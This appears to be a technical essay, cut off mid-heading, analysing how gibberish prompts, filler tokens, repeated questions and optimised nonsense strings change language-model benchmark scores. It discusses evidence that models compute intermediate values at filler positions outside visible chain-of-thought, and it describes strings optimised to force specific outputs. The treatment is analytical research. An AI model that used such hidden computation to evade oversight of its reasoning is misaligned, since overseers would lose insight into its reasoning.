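A few ordinary words can greatly change a score. In one test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, had to classify online comments. It gave almost no answers that the scoring program could read when it had neither a system text nor demonstrations, but nearly all of its answers were readable when it had a system text. If the English fragments in the gibberish prompts had a similar effect, the nonsense around them might have added nothing, or even lowered the score.

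The experiment has no condition that would settle whether structure alone drives accuracy. An obvious test would keep the scaffolding ("Pick the mark. No extra text. One char." and the final line) and delete the nonsense. If Qwen3.5-27B still scored about 55%, the gibberish would have a presence effect of roughly zero. If it scored 41%, the nonsense strings would have a surprisingly large effect. The experiment also has no run with only the question and the answer-format rule, so the published scores can't be divided into a presence effect and a content effect.

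One could defend the conclusion by counting the scaffolding as part of the "structural constraints". Batorski and colleagues may well mean this, since they describe the remaining English as the minimum needed to dictate the output format. But an instruction like "No extra text" works only if the model understands it. The result would then be that a few short instructions can work as well as a whole story, which is plausible and much less surprising.

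### Tiles, shadows and catalogue cards

Many of the readable prompts for multiple-choice questions are related to the task, although the comparison with gibberish also assumes that they are not. The GPQA prompt found for Qwen3.5-27B describes four coloured tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot, and asks for that tile's letter. The one for Qwen3.5-0.8B asks for the only one of four figures, marked A to D, with an unbroken shadow. An MMLU-Pro prompt lists six beams for a bridge, five of them cracked, warped or too short.

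These are multiple-choice questions told as stories. Batorski and colleagues nearly say this when they analyze a MuSR prompt about a librarian, noting that its line about four catalogue cards "reframes the four answer options as four catalog cards". The word filter can't catch this because it bans particular words, and a sentence about tiles contains none of them.

Their evidence that the prompts are unrelated to the tasks comes from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. For each prompt and task description, they averaged a model's internal states over all the tokens, then measured the angle between the two averages. The readable prompts were about as far from the task descriptions as random texts were. Such an average mostly reflects topic and vocabulary. "Slide the tiles until the single one clicks into place" and "choose the correct answer" share little vocabulary, although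 both mean picking the one item that fits. The comparison also used only GSM8K, MATH-500, MedQA and MuSR, so it didn't cover the GPQA prompts in the gibberish experiment.

Another of their experiments suggests that the line about choosing matters. They split prompts for MuSR into parts and added the parts back one at a time. With only the format rule, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored close to chance. Adding the "duty", the sentence that tells the model to select one card, was one of the steps that raised accuracy substantially. This evidence is weak, though, because the MuSR scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests a test of only 50 questions and a standard error of 7 points.

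So on GPQA, a story and a few blunt fragments, both about picking one item, gave similar scores. Both amount to little more than an instruction to choose an option. The scribe prompt for MATH-500 would have been a better starting point for a gibberish comparison, because it doesn't describe the task, even metaphorically.

### The best of many against the first of its kind

A search selected both the readable and the gibberish prompts, whereas the seven generic prompts came straight from earlier papers. Searching raises scores by finding prompts that really are better and by favouring prompts that happened to score well on the questions used to choose them.

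The luck is easy to estimate. If $K$ prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the best observed score exceeds the true accuracy by about

$$\kappa_K \times \mathrm{SE}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four prompts and 1.77 for sixteen. With 16 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points, so the best of only four prompts will look about 13 points too good. With 256 questions, the excess is about 3 points.

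Real searches show errors of this size. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and kept any version that scored higher. When 16 questions were used to choose between versions, the final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points above accuracy on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap fell to 1 to 5 points. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the best of nine prompts gained 1.3 points on 100 validation questions, less than the 2.6 that luck alone would typically give. A search on mathematics problems in the same study gained 6.0 points, which luck alone would match less than 5% of the time, and most of that gain remained on new questions.

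Batorski and colleagues avoid this error by reporting scores on questions that the search never used, which many papers on prompts don't do. If anything, luck favoured the generic prompts, because their 41.1% is the best of seven scores on the test questions.

But testing on held-out questions doesn't make an unsearched prompt comparable with a searched one. An experiment with older models shows how much the best nonsense string can differ from a typical one. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) put random tokens between a text and its label, where people normally write "Answer:". They drew 160 strings, chose the one that did best on 64 labelled examples and tested it on other data. The table gives average accuracy over nine classification tasks, in per cent.

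| Model | "Answer:" | A random string, no search | Best of 160 random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 |

On all three models, a random string scores lower than "Answer:" and the best of 160 random strings scores higher. One could therefore argue that meaning matters by citing the middle column, or that it doesn't by citing the right-hand one. The search also tailors the string to the task. The best string for one set of film reviews, "cancell BlakesteamappsGr", scored 85.9% there with GPT2-XL but 43.8% on another set, where guessing gives 50%.

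Lu and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K with Mistral-7B. The average random string scored 37.8%, "Let's think step by step" 38.3% and the best random string 47.3%. Luck might explain the best string's entire lead over the average. Every score is a multiple of 1/64, and they seem to have chosen and scored the strings on the same 64 test problems. If 160 strings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 16 points above the average by chance, more than the observed 9.5. Correlated errors would make the expected lead smaller, but probably not negligible.

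Batorski and colleagues don't report how the average gibberish candidate scored on GPQA, so their result shows only that some gibberish works. The quality of the search clearly matters for readable prompts. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the candidates instead of the 27-billion one, Qwen3.5-27B's score on GSM8K fell from 92.0% to 79.3%, below the 83.1% it reaches with "Let's think step by step".

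The fairest comparison in the paper's data is with PromptWizard, which also searches for prompts but uses ones about the task. Qwen3.5-27B scored 49.6% on GPQA with PromptWizard. Against that score, the advantage of gibberish drops from 14.1 points to 5.6, and 5.6 points is about one standard error of a single score.

### An answer limit of 256 tokens

Responses cut off before the answer could account for much of what remains. According to the implementation notes, each response was limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Most of the generic prompts ask for intermediate text (a plan, a general principle, a chain of smaller questions). A model that follows such a prompt on a graduate-level physics problem can easily reach the limit before it gives an answer. The phrases "No extra text" and "One char" prevent this by calling for a short response.

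Qwen3.5-27B's scores fit this explanation fairly well. Analogical prompting, which has the model recall related problems before solving the real one, gave its lowest scores on GSM8K (47.3%) and MATH-500 (18.0%). On OpenBookQA, a set of easy science questions, the same prompt scored 94.4%, and the search found nothing better than the generic prompts. MuSR fits less well, because its stories are long and the search brought no gain there either.

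The baselines are also far below what this model can do. Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the model, lists 85.5% on GPQA Diamond, a selected part of GPQA, and 86.1% on MMLU-Pro. The best generic prompts of Batorski and colleagues reached 41.1% and 48.8%. Qwen's figures allow long reasoning, so the gap doesn't point to a mistake, but it does show how much the test conditions lowered the model's scores. According to Qwen's page for the 9-billion-parameter version, the Qwen3.5 models reason at length before answering by default. This was probably switched off here, because few responses would otherwise have reached an answer within 256 tokens.

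The limit could account for the published Step-Back score by cutting off only about a quarter of the responses. If the rest were right as often as the responses to gibberish, accuracy would be about 0.745 × 55.2%, or the published 41.1%. Batorski and colleagues added the same "Final Answer:" rule to the plain commands in their steering tests so that differences in answer format wouldn't affect the comparison. But the rule doesn't make it possible to extract an answer from a response that stops before its last line, and they don't report parse rates.

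A limit like this has distorted a search before. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, examined an automatic search that had apparently fixed a small model's poor scores. The original set-up made the model reason within a tight token limit, and the scoring program could not read any of its 556 answers. The gain came from making answers readable. Switching off the reasoning, which the search had never tried, worked about as well with less than half the tokens.

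Wordy answers can lose points even when they aren't cut off. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a scoring program took the last option mentioned in a response as the model's answer. When models answered and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program scored an option from the explanation instead. This created a false difference of 29.8 points.

The missing comparison is a short, meaningful instruction such as "Reply with the letter only". Batorski and colleagues came close to testing one by accident. The single prompt that their search selected for Qwen3.5-27B across all seven benchmarks tells the model to leave out context, justification and explanation, and to return only the option label or the value. It is a request for brevity in rather technical language, with no story or hidden theme. It scored 50.8% on GPQA, about two thirds of the way from the best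 generic prompt's score to the gibberish prompt's score, and on average it did as well as the seven specialised prompts.

### Where nonsense failed

The strongest result in the gibberish experiment is that gibberish failed to match readable prompts at getting models to choose option A, even though both kinds of prompt were found by search. Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the questions with readable prompts and 56.7% with gibberish, a gap of 43 points, or about eight standard errors. The gap was 26 points for Llama, 17 for OLMo, and only 5 for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

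A printed example makes the reason fairly clear. It describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a cloud, adds that among a sequence of options "the first one is the only presence felt", and asks for the letter of the first breath. The model evidently applied this to the answer options. Gibberish has no good way to convey "first". The printed gibberish prompt includes "0:: is the fixed gate. Emit ^0.", which at best hints at the first option.

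The difference between the goals resembles the one between irrelevant and misleading instructions. The question already implies that the model should find the right answer, but only the prompt can tell it to choose A whether or not A is correct. The mathematics tests show a similar pattern. Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime number on 65.7% of the GSM8K problems when told to do so directly, but on only 15.4% with searched prompts that hinted at the idea, for instance by mentioning an object that nobody can split into smaller pieces.

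Batorski and colleagues conclude from the option-A result that such specific steering "strictly requires a coherent natural language narrative". That goes too far, because the command "Always pick the first answer" is not a narrative, yet it got Qwen3.5-27B to choose A 92.2% of the time. The gibberish prompts were unlikely to include such a command, since the writer model could keep only the English needed for answering directly, picking a letter, staying brief and formatting the answer. Adding "First option. Always." to the gibberish would test whether a short command is enough without a narrative.

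## Why can meaningless tokens change what a model computes?

Filler tokens are a cleaner test of meaningless text than the gibberish prompts of Batorski and colleagues, because a row of dots or counting numbers contains no instruction. When Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, it solved 45% of them. With the numbers from 1 to 300 inserted between the problem and the answer, it solved 51%. The numbers were the same every time, so they gave no information about any one problem. They could still change the answers because a model computes something at every token, even when the token is meaningless.

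### What an extra token adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. DeepSeek V3 has about 60. A transformer keeps an internal state at each token's position, and every layer updates each state in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the state at each position separately. Adding 100 dots to a prompt for DeepSeek V3 therefore adds about 6,000 of these updates.

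Attention is a weighted average. To update one position, a layer computes a score $s_j$ for each position $j$ it can draw on, and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights always sum to one, so any weight on an added token comes out of the weight on the rest. Let $R$ be the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the original tokens and $F$ the same sum over the filler. Every original weight then shrinks by the factor

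$$\lambda = \frac{R}{R+F}$$

Attention dilution occurs when many meaningless tokens, each with a small weight, together take a large share of attention from the real tokens. Suppose that 20 real tokens all have a score of 0, so each has a weight of 5%. If 20 dots with a score of −2 are added, each dot gets only 0.6%, and the real tokens' total share falls to 88%. With 200 dots, it falls to 42%, although each dot gets only 0.3%.

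Filler can also provide room for extra computation, but only if it comes after the question. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so dots before the question can't hold anything about it, as a reply on Redwood Research's blog explains. With dots after the question, the model can process parts of the question in parallel and pass the results to the position where the answer begins.

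Extra meaningless tokens don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. Information reaches a later position only by moving up a layer, so the chain has to fit into about 60 layers whether the prompt contains ten dots or a thousand. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. On the same competition problems, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% when it could use 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

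### Early failures and later gains

The first tests found no benefit. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, which didn't help. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, asked models to write something like "a b c d e" before solving a problem, and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better. A fixed string can't provide information about any particular task, so a commenter on Sachan's post argued that filler should always be neutral or harmful. But filler may still help by giving the model more room to work on what the question already contains.

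*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use meaningless tokens for computation. On certain tasks, models that wrote dots did as well as models that wrote out their reasoning, but they needed special training on problems whose steps can run in parallel. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes models trained to write short sequences of new, initially meaningless tokens instead of reasoning in words. Their performance stayed comparable with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. After such training the tokens are no longer filler, because the ones the model writes depend on the question.

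Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, then found gains in models without any such training, including the Opus 4.5 result above. He used 907 mostly easy competition problems and a set of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Each prompt had ten demonstrations and told the model to give only a number. The filler was a count to 300 after a competition problem and to 100 after an arithmetic one. In separate runs, the prompt had no filler and stated the problem five or ten times. For eight of the models, the table gives the percentage accuracy without added text and the change in percentage points with it.

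| Model | Competition | Filler | Repetition | Arithmetic | Filler | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | +5.8 | +6.0 | 46.8 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1, 47.1 | +7.2 | +6.6 | 53.2 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | +1.1 | +4.2 | 16.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | +2.2 | +1.6 | 16.7 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | +2.1 | +4.0 | 25.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
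| Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 | 12.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 15.7 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 15.0 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

(Gemini 3 Pro has two baseline runs on the competition problems, one for each comparison.)

Across all 17 models that Greenblatt tested with filler, the mean change on arithmetic is only +1.4 points, but single models range from −21.4 to +13.6. Every model that solved 25% or less of the arithmetic without filler changed by at most 1.5 points. All the stronger models gained between 5.7 and 13.6 points, except Gemini 3 Pro, which fell by 21.4. Greenblatt doesn't explain that fall. The filler was a row of numbers, so it might have interfered with the arithmetic or with the format of the answer. Knowing how many of the model's answers could be parsed would help to tell which.

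The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gains. Greenblatt's prompt included a sentence saying that the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem", and a reader wondered whether this sentence alone improved accuracy. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the sentence and 50.4% without it. It also scored 51.1% when the prompt described the filler numbers as "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the original 45.2%. The kind of filler also made little difference for this model, which scored 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum.

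### Repeating the question

Repeating the question is a useful comparison because it adds meaningful text but no new information. It may help for a reason that doesn't apply to dots. Every position in the second copy can draw on the whole question, whereas early positions in the first copy can't draw on later words.

For Opus 4.5, filler and repetition work about equally well, which suggests that this model mainly benefits from the extra positions. For GPT-5.2 on arithmetic, repetition adds 8.3 points and filler adds 1.2, so repeating the question itself seems to matter. Greenblatt didn't match the two kinds of text in length, so this comparison is rough.

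The benefit of repeating the prompt is fairly general in models that aren't reasoning at length. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found 47 wins and no losses in 70 combinations of model and benchmark, counting a win or a loss when a paired test gave a p-value below 0.1. Chance alone would produce three or four of each. On a custom task called NameIndex, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score from 21.3% to 97.3%. There are exceptions. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku.

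### Reading the values at the dots

If filler provides room for extra computation, some of that computation should be visible at the filler positions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for it in open models, using four tasks that each require an intermediate value. For example, to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the model needs 74 and 6 before it can answer 80. Another task defines a few variables with nonsense names, some in terms of others, and asks for the value of an expression. The prompts contained five demonstrations with filler, and the model had to answer immediately.

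| Task | Model | No filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| | Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 39 | 48 |
| Letter of an unnamed city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18.4 | 36.4 |
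| | Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 46 |

These scores are from filler lengths at or near the best, so they slightly overstate the smaller gains, but on the equations every length gave a significant gain. Filler before the question didn't help on any of these tasks, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. On the one-fact task, the order of the filler mattered as well as the number of positions. Scores were about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with the same symbols in order.

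The model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to reason in words, solved 28.7% of the equations with no filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. These figures cover only the 71% of 1,300 attempts that followed the required format, so they could be biased if the model followed it more often on easy problems. But the gain was about as large when Brauer and colleagues supplied the filler, so such bias probably isn't the main cause of the gain.

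They found the intermediate values with a technique called the logit lens. A transformer's last step converts the final state at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to states from earlier layers to show which token each state is closest to. With ten dots after a question about two elements, the number for one element appears most strongly at the first few dots and the number for the other at later ones. Their sum appears in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answers wrongly, the two numbers are usually still there but the sum is missing, so the model has retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

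This reading requires the researcher to know which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore also built a procedure that doesn't:

1. Record the states at every filler position and layer.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers.
3. Subtract each token's average score over all questions, which removes tokens that are always present.
4. Add up what remains over all positions and layers, and keep the top 50 tokens.
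5. Ask another language model what the first model was working on, without showing it the question.

Even without the fifth step, the value of the hidden variable was among the top two numbers for 82% of the equation problems that DeepSeek V3 solved. For the sum of two facts, both numbers were in the top two only 35% of the time. The second language model raised this to 82%, partly by using element names that also appeared in the list. Its accuracy fell to 39% when the researchers replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, so it was not relying on the names alone.

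A value can be readable from a state without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that had the same number to add but different facts. They took what the model had stored at the 100 dots in one question and inserted it at the dots in the other. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. So the dots carry some, but not all, of the information the model uses.

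Filler also diluted attention to the question in the same model. At layer 40, the position where the answer begins gave 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler, but 3% or 4% with it. The dots received 13% to 18% and drew on the question, so the answer depended less on the question directly and more on what the dots had taken from it. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values have a name or a number, so the results don't show how much of this would be readable on an ordinary benchmark.

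### Slashes before the question

A model can't use filler that comes before the question to compute anything about it, yet *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* reports gains from filler in that position too. Shi and colleagues put a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question for six models, which could write out their solutions. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024, a harder test.

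They explain this by what happens in the first layer. The slashes take some attention away from the real tokens. Because they are all alike, they also add nearly the same vector to the attention output at each real token:

$$\text{new output} = \lambda \times \text{old output} + b$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dilution factor and $b$ is the contribution of the slashes. According to Shi and colleagues, this change makes the inputs to the MLP more variable, so fewer of its internal values (activations) are close to zero and more are large. Digits, operators and conjunctions have more near-zero activations than other tokens. Shi and colleagues suggest that strengthening these tokens' activations improves reasoning.

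Their measurements support parts of this account. Attention to the real tokens falls in the first layer, although this pattern disappears in the second and third, and applying the formula directly produces fewer near-zero activations. But the derivation treats $b$ as random noise with an average of zero, which fits poorly with the idea that the slashes are supposed to push every token in roughly the same direction. A constant push doesn't by itself make activations more variable. The last step, from stronger activations to better reasoning, is a conjecture.

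Shi and colleagues tested this account by pushing near-zero activations outward in the first layer without adding any tokens. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 72.4% to 73.4% with this change and to 75.0% with slashes. Llama-3.1-8B went from 43.0% to 45.8% with the change and to 44.9% with slashes. These results are compatible with the account, but one point on MATH-500 is only five problems, and the method has settings that affect the score.

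The gains are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the largest gain, 5.2 points, amounts to about one and a half questions per run, averaged over five runs. Llama's gain on MATH-500 was 0.3 points in the main comparison, but different parts of the paper give its score without slashes as 41.8%, 43.0% and 35.4%. All twelve changes in the main comparison are positive, which would be unlikely if the slashes had no effect and their number was chosen without regard to the scores. In a further comparison, Shi and colleagues tried various lengths and kept the best one, which can make random variation look like a small gain. Yet even at the best length, question marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 72.4% to 69.6%.

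This same model gained 19 points from placeholder Latin in about the same position. Slashes added 2.3 points to a score of 72.3%, which is close to the model's score on the bare question. Any effect of long rows of tokens in that position is therefore probably far too small to explain the Latin result.

### Where results disagree

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, varied both the kind and the number of filler tokens, using spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes and padding tokens. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 of them just before the final "Answer:". These are some accuracies with spaces, in per cent, on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge:

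| Model | MMLU, none | 64 spaces | 256 spaces | ARC, none | 64 spaces | 256 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.7 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 |

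With thousands of spaces, most scores fall towards chance. Jang, Yang and Augenstein conclude that small models benefit most because the extra positions make up for their limited capacity. SmolLM2, the smallest, gains a lot, but Gemma, the next smallest, loses accuracy on both benchmarks. There is also a simpler explanation. The scoring program compared the probabilities of the option letters, a method that Hua and colleagues found very sensitive to wording. If SmolLM2 tends to favour one letter and the spaces weaken that tendency, its score will rise without any extra computation about the question. Counting how often it chose each letter would test this.

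Greenblatt found the opposite relation, with gains mainly in the strongest models. His models had to produce an exact number, so a weaker preference for a particular answer letter couldn't have helped them. The effect also depends on training. Adding 64 line breaks lowered the ARC accuracy of OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model, for most of its pre-training, but raised it by about a point after instruction tuning.

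The task can matter more than the model. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations of Brauer and colleagues but only 1.3 on Greenblatt's arithmetic, and the exchange on Redwood Research's blog also mentions a test of this model with no significant gain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that the effect also varied by task in Qwen3-235B, which was tested with 17 kinds of filler and 1,000 problems per task. Every kind improved the model's count of the variables in a piece of code, and none helped with nested arithmetic, which the model rarely got right anyway. On four-digit multiplication, the result depended on the filler. Filler apparently helps when the model can nearly solve the problem in one pass, and does little when the problem is far too hard for it.

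Demonstrations can reverse the effect of filler. On multiplication, random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy without demonstrations but raised it when the prompt had ten demonstrations containing the same filler. The kinds of filler that worked best without demonstrations lowered accuracy with them. One possible reason is that the model learns from the demonstrations to answer normally after the filler.

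Some of the gains from filler placed after the question don't come from computation about the question. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, filler still improved multiplication in prompts without demonstrations. The filler positions then held nothing about the problem, so the cause must be something like a change in attention or in the position of the answer. Shi and colleagues give a similar explanation for slashes. An improvement from filler after the question therefore isn't enough to show hidden reasoning.

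The position of the filler explains some of the remaining disagreement. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler before the question, whereas Shi and colleagues did, but a gain of two points would be easy to miss in a test of 800 questions. The models tested by Shi and colleagues also wrote out a solution, while those tested by Brauer and colleagues had to answer immediately. In a separate case, where a row of slashes came at the very end of the prompt, a model tested by Shi and colleagues continued the row and scored 0%.

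### Filler as a baseline

A researcher who replaces an instruction with dots usually wants a control that only takes up space. If the filler also changes the model's score, it changes the content effect, which is the score with the instruction minus the score with the filler. For example, some advice placed after the problem might raise Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on the competition problems. Counting to 300 also raises the score to 51%, so with that control the advice has a content effect of zero, even if the model made good use of it. Other advice might leave Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score unchanged at 53.2%. Counting to 100 lowered that score to 31.8%, so with that control the useless advice has a content effect of 21.4 points.

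The choice of filler can change a model's score by more than the effect a researcher hopes to measure. Without filler, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems used by Baherwani and colleagues. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while adding lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones. If a real prompt scored 92%, its content would appear to have no effect when compared with the Fibonacci numbers, but an effect of about 90 points when compared with the animals.

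The position of the filler also limits its effects. Dots that replace a system prompt come before the question, so they can dilute attention or shift positions, but the model can't use them to work on the problem. Dots that replace written reasoning come after the question, so they can have the same effects and also give the model room to work on the problem. If a model scores as well with these dots as with its own reasoning, the words of that reasoning may have been unnecessary, but the model may still have carried out some of the same steps while processing the dots.

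## Can text that is meaningless to people carry information for a model?

Dots and counting numbers are the same for every question, so they carry no information about the task, but other text that looks just as empty can. Certain strings of apparent noise make a model write one particular sentence, and models can often work out what a passage is about when nonsense words replace its nouns and verbs. A researcher who judges by eye whether a prompt is meaningless may therefore choose a control that still contains part of the instruction.

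### How the task gets into the text

Whether a text can carry information about a task depends on how someone produced it. Suppose a random number generator draws a string $c$ without any reference to the task $T$. Then $P(c \mid T) = P(c)$, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(T \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(c)} = P(T)$$

A string chosen independently of the task doesn't help any reader, however capable, infer what the task is. It may still change a score, for instance by diluting attention, but not by revealing the task. If the task has any influence on which text is used in the prompt, the text does carry information about the task.

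| Text | How the task influences it |
|---|---|
| Characters drawn at random | Not at all |
| String optimised for a target | Through the scores that guide the search |
| Demonstrations with words deleted | Through the remaining words and the scores |
| Instruction rewritten with nonsense words | Through grammar, word order and the ordinary words left in it |

A limited search can add only a little information. Lu and colleagues picked the best of 160 random strings, which adds at most $\log_2 160 \approx 7.3$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An optimiser makes many more choices, and a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold up to $20 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 300$ bits.

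### Optimising a string token by token

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for strings that make a model write a chosen sentence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. Their program starts with 20 exclamation marks and computes how improbable the target is after them:

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of the target. The program estimates which single-token replacements would reduce $L$, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It repeats these steps up to 1,000 times.

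The result looks like noise because nothing in $L$ rewards grammar or spelling, and unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones. But it often contains traces of the target. The string for a sentence about a genus of worms includes "genus" and "family" among fragments of code. The string for a request for help announcing a unique new product ends with "uniqueNEW announaching product and seek".

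LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 chat model, exactly reproduced 40% of 200 Wikipedia sentences, 29% of 200 news headlines and 20% of 200 sentences from business e-mails. Vicuna-7B reproduced 66%, 40% and 35%, respectively. Longer strings can hold more information, and extending them to 30 tokens raised LLaMA2's Wikipedia figure from 40% to 67%.

LLaMA2-7B predicted the Wikipedia targets better from these strings than from natural prompts. Its average loss with the strings was 0.60, which corresponds to a typical probability of 55% per token, compared with 15% for natural prompts. Vicuna-7B did better with natural prompts, at 91% against 77% for the strings. Removing one token from the strings reduced the success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation reduced it to below 3%, whereas ordinary instructions seldom depend so heavily on punctuation.

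### Which tokens matter

A year earlier, *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) had compared human and machine-made prompts for recalling facts, such as which continent a place is on. On OPT-1.3b, a small model from 2022, five-token machine-made prompts scored 46.1% and human ones 28.8%. One machine-made prompt put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of the place. Naming a continent is a strong hint that the answer should be one. It may also make the model more likely to answer "Antarctica", which would help if many of the places are there.

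Kervadec and colleagues also recorded which units in the model's MLP layers each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. They suggest that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit. But a difference in active units doesn't show that the model takes no meaning from "Antarctica". The overlap between types also tended to be higher in the larger of their two models.

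In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) took 208 natural prompts and, for each one, found a ten-token string that made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation. They then deleted tokens from each string for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the strings and removed about a fifth of all tokens. Many of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation or bits of code, which probably only filled the fixed length.

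Next they tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, even though deleting the original token would have changed the continuation. In these cases the position has to be filled, but it hardly matters which token fills it, much like a presence effect for a single token. Other tokens had only a few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

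The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace. The model computes the first word of its continuation at that position, and the last token usually led naturally into that word. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occurred in the training data, but the pair at the boundary between string and continuation was about as common as pairs in ordinary text. A few ordinary words at the very end of a control prompt can therefore matter far more than their number suggests.

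The researchers could also tell which tokens were important once they had seen the continuation. Tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. So the strings are less opaque than they look, although knowing the continuation makes the important tokens easier to recognise.

These experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, and one of the original reasons for running them has weakened. Rakotonirina and colleagues note that models now respond so well to plain language that machine-made strings are hardly needed for retrieving facts. Later work supports some of the earlier findings. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) reports that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rarer nouns, and that a small share of a model's activations is enough to distinguish them from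 natural text. Researchers have also begun to search other kinds of text, including the mixture of nonsense and plain English that Batorski and colleagues tested, and ordinary examples with words deleted.

### Deleting words from demonstrations

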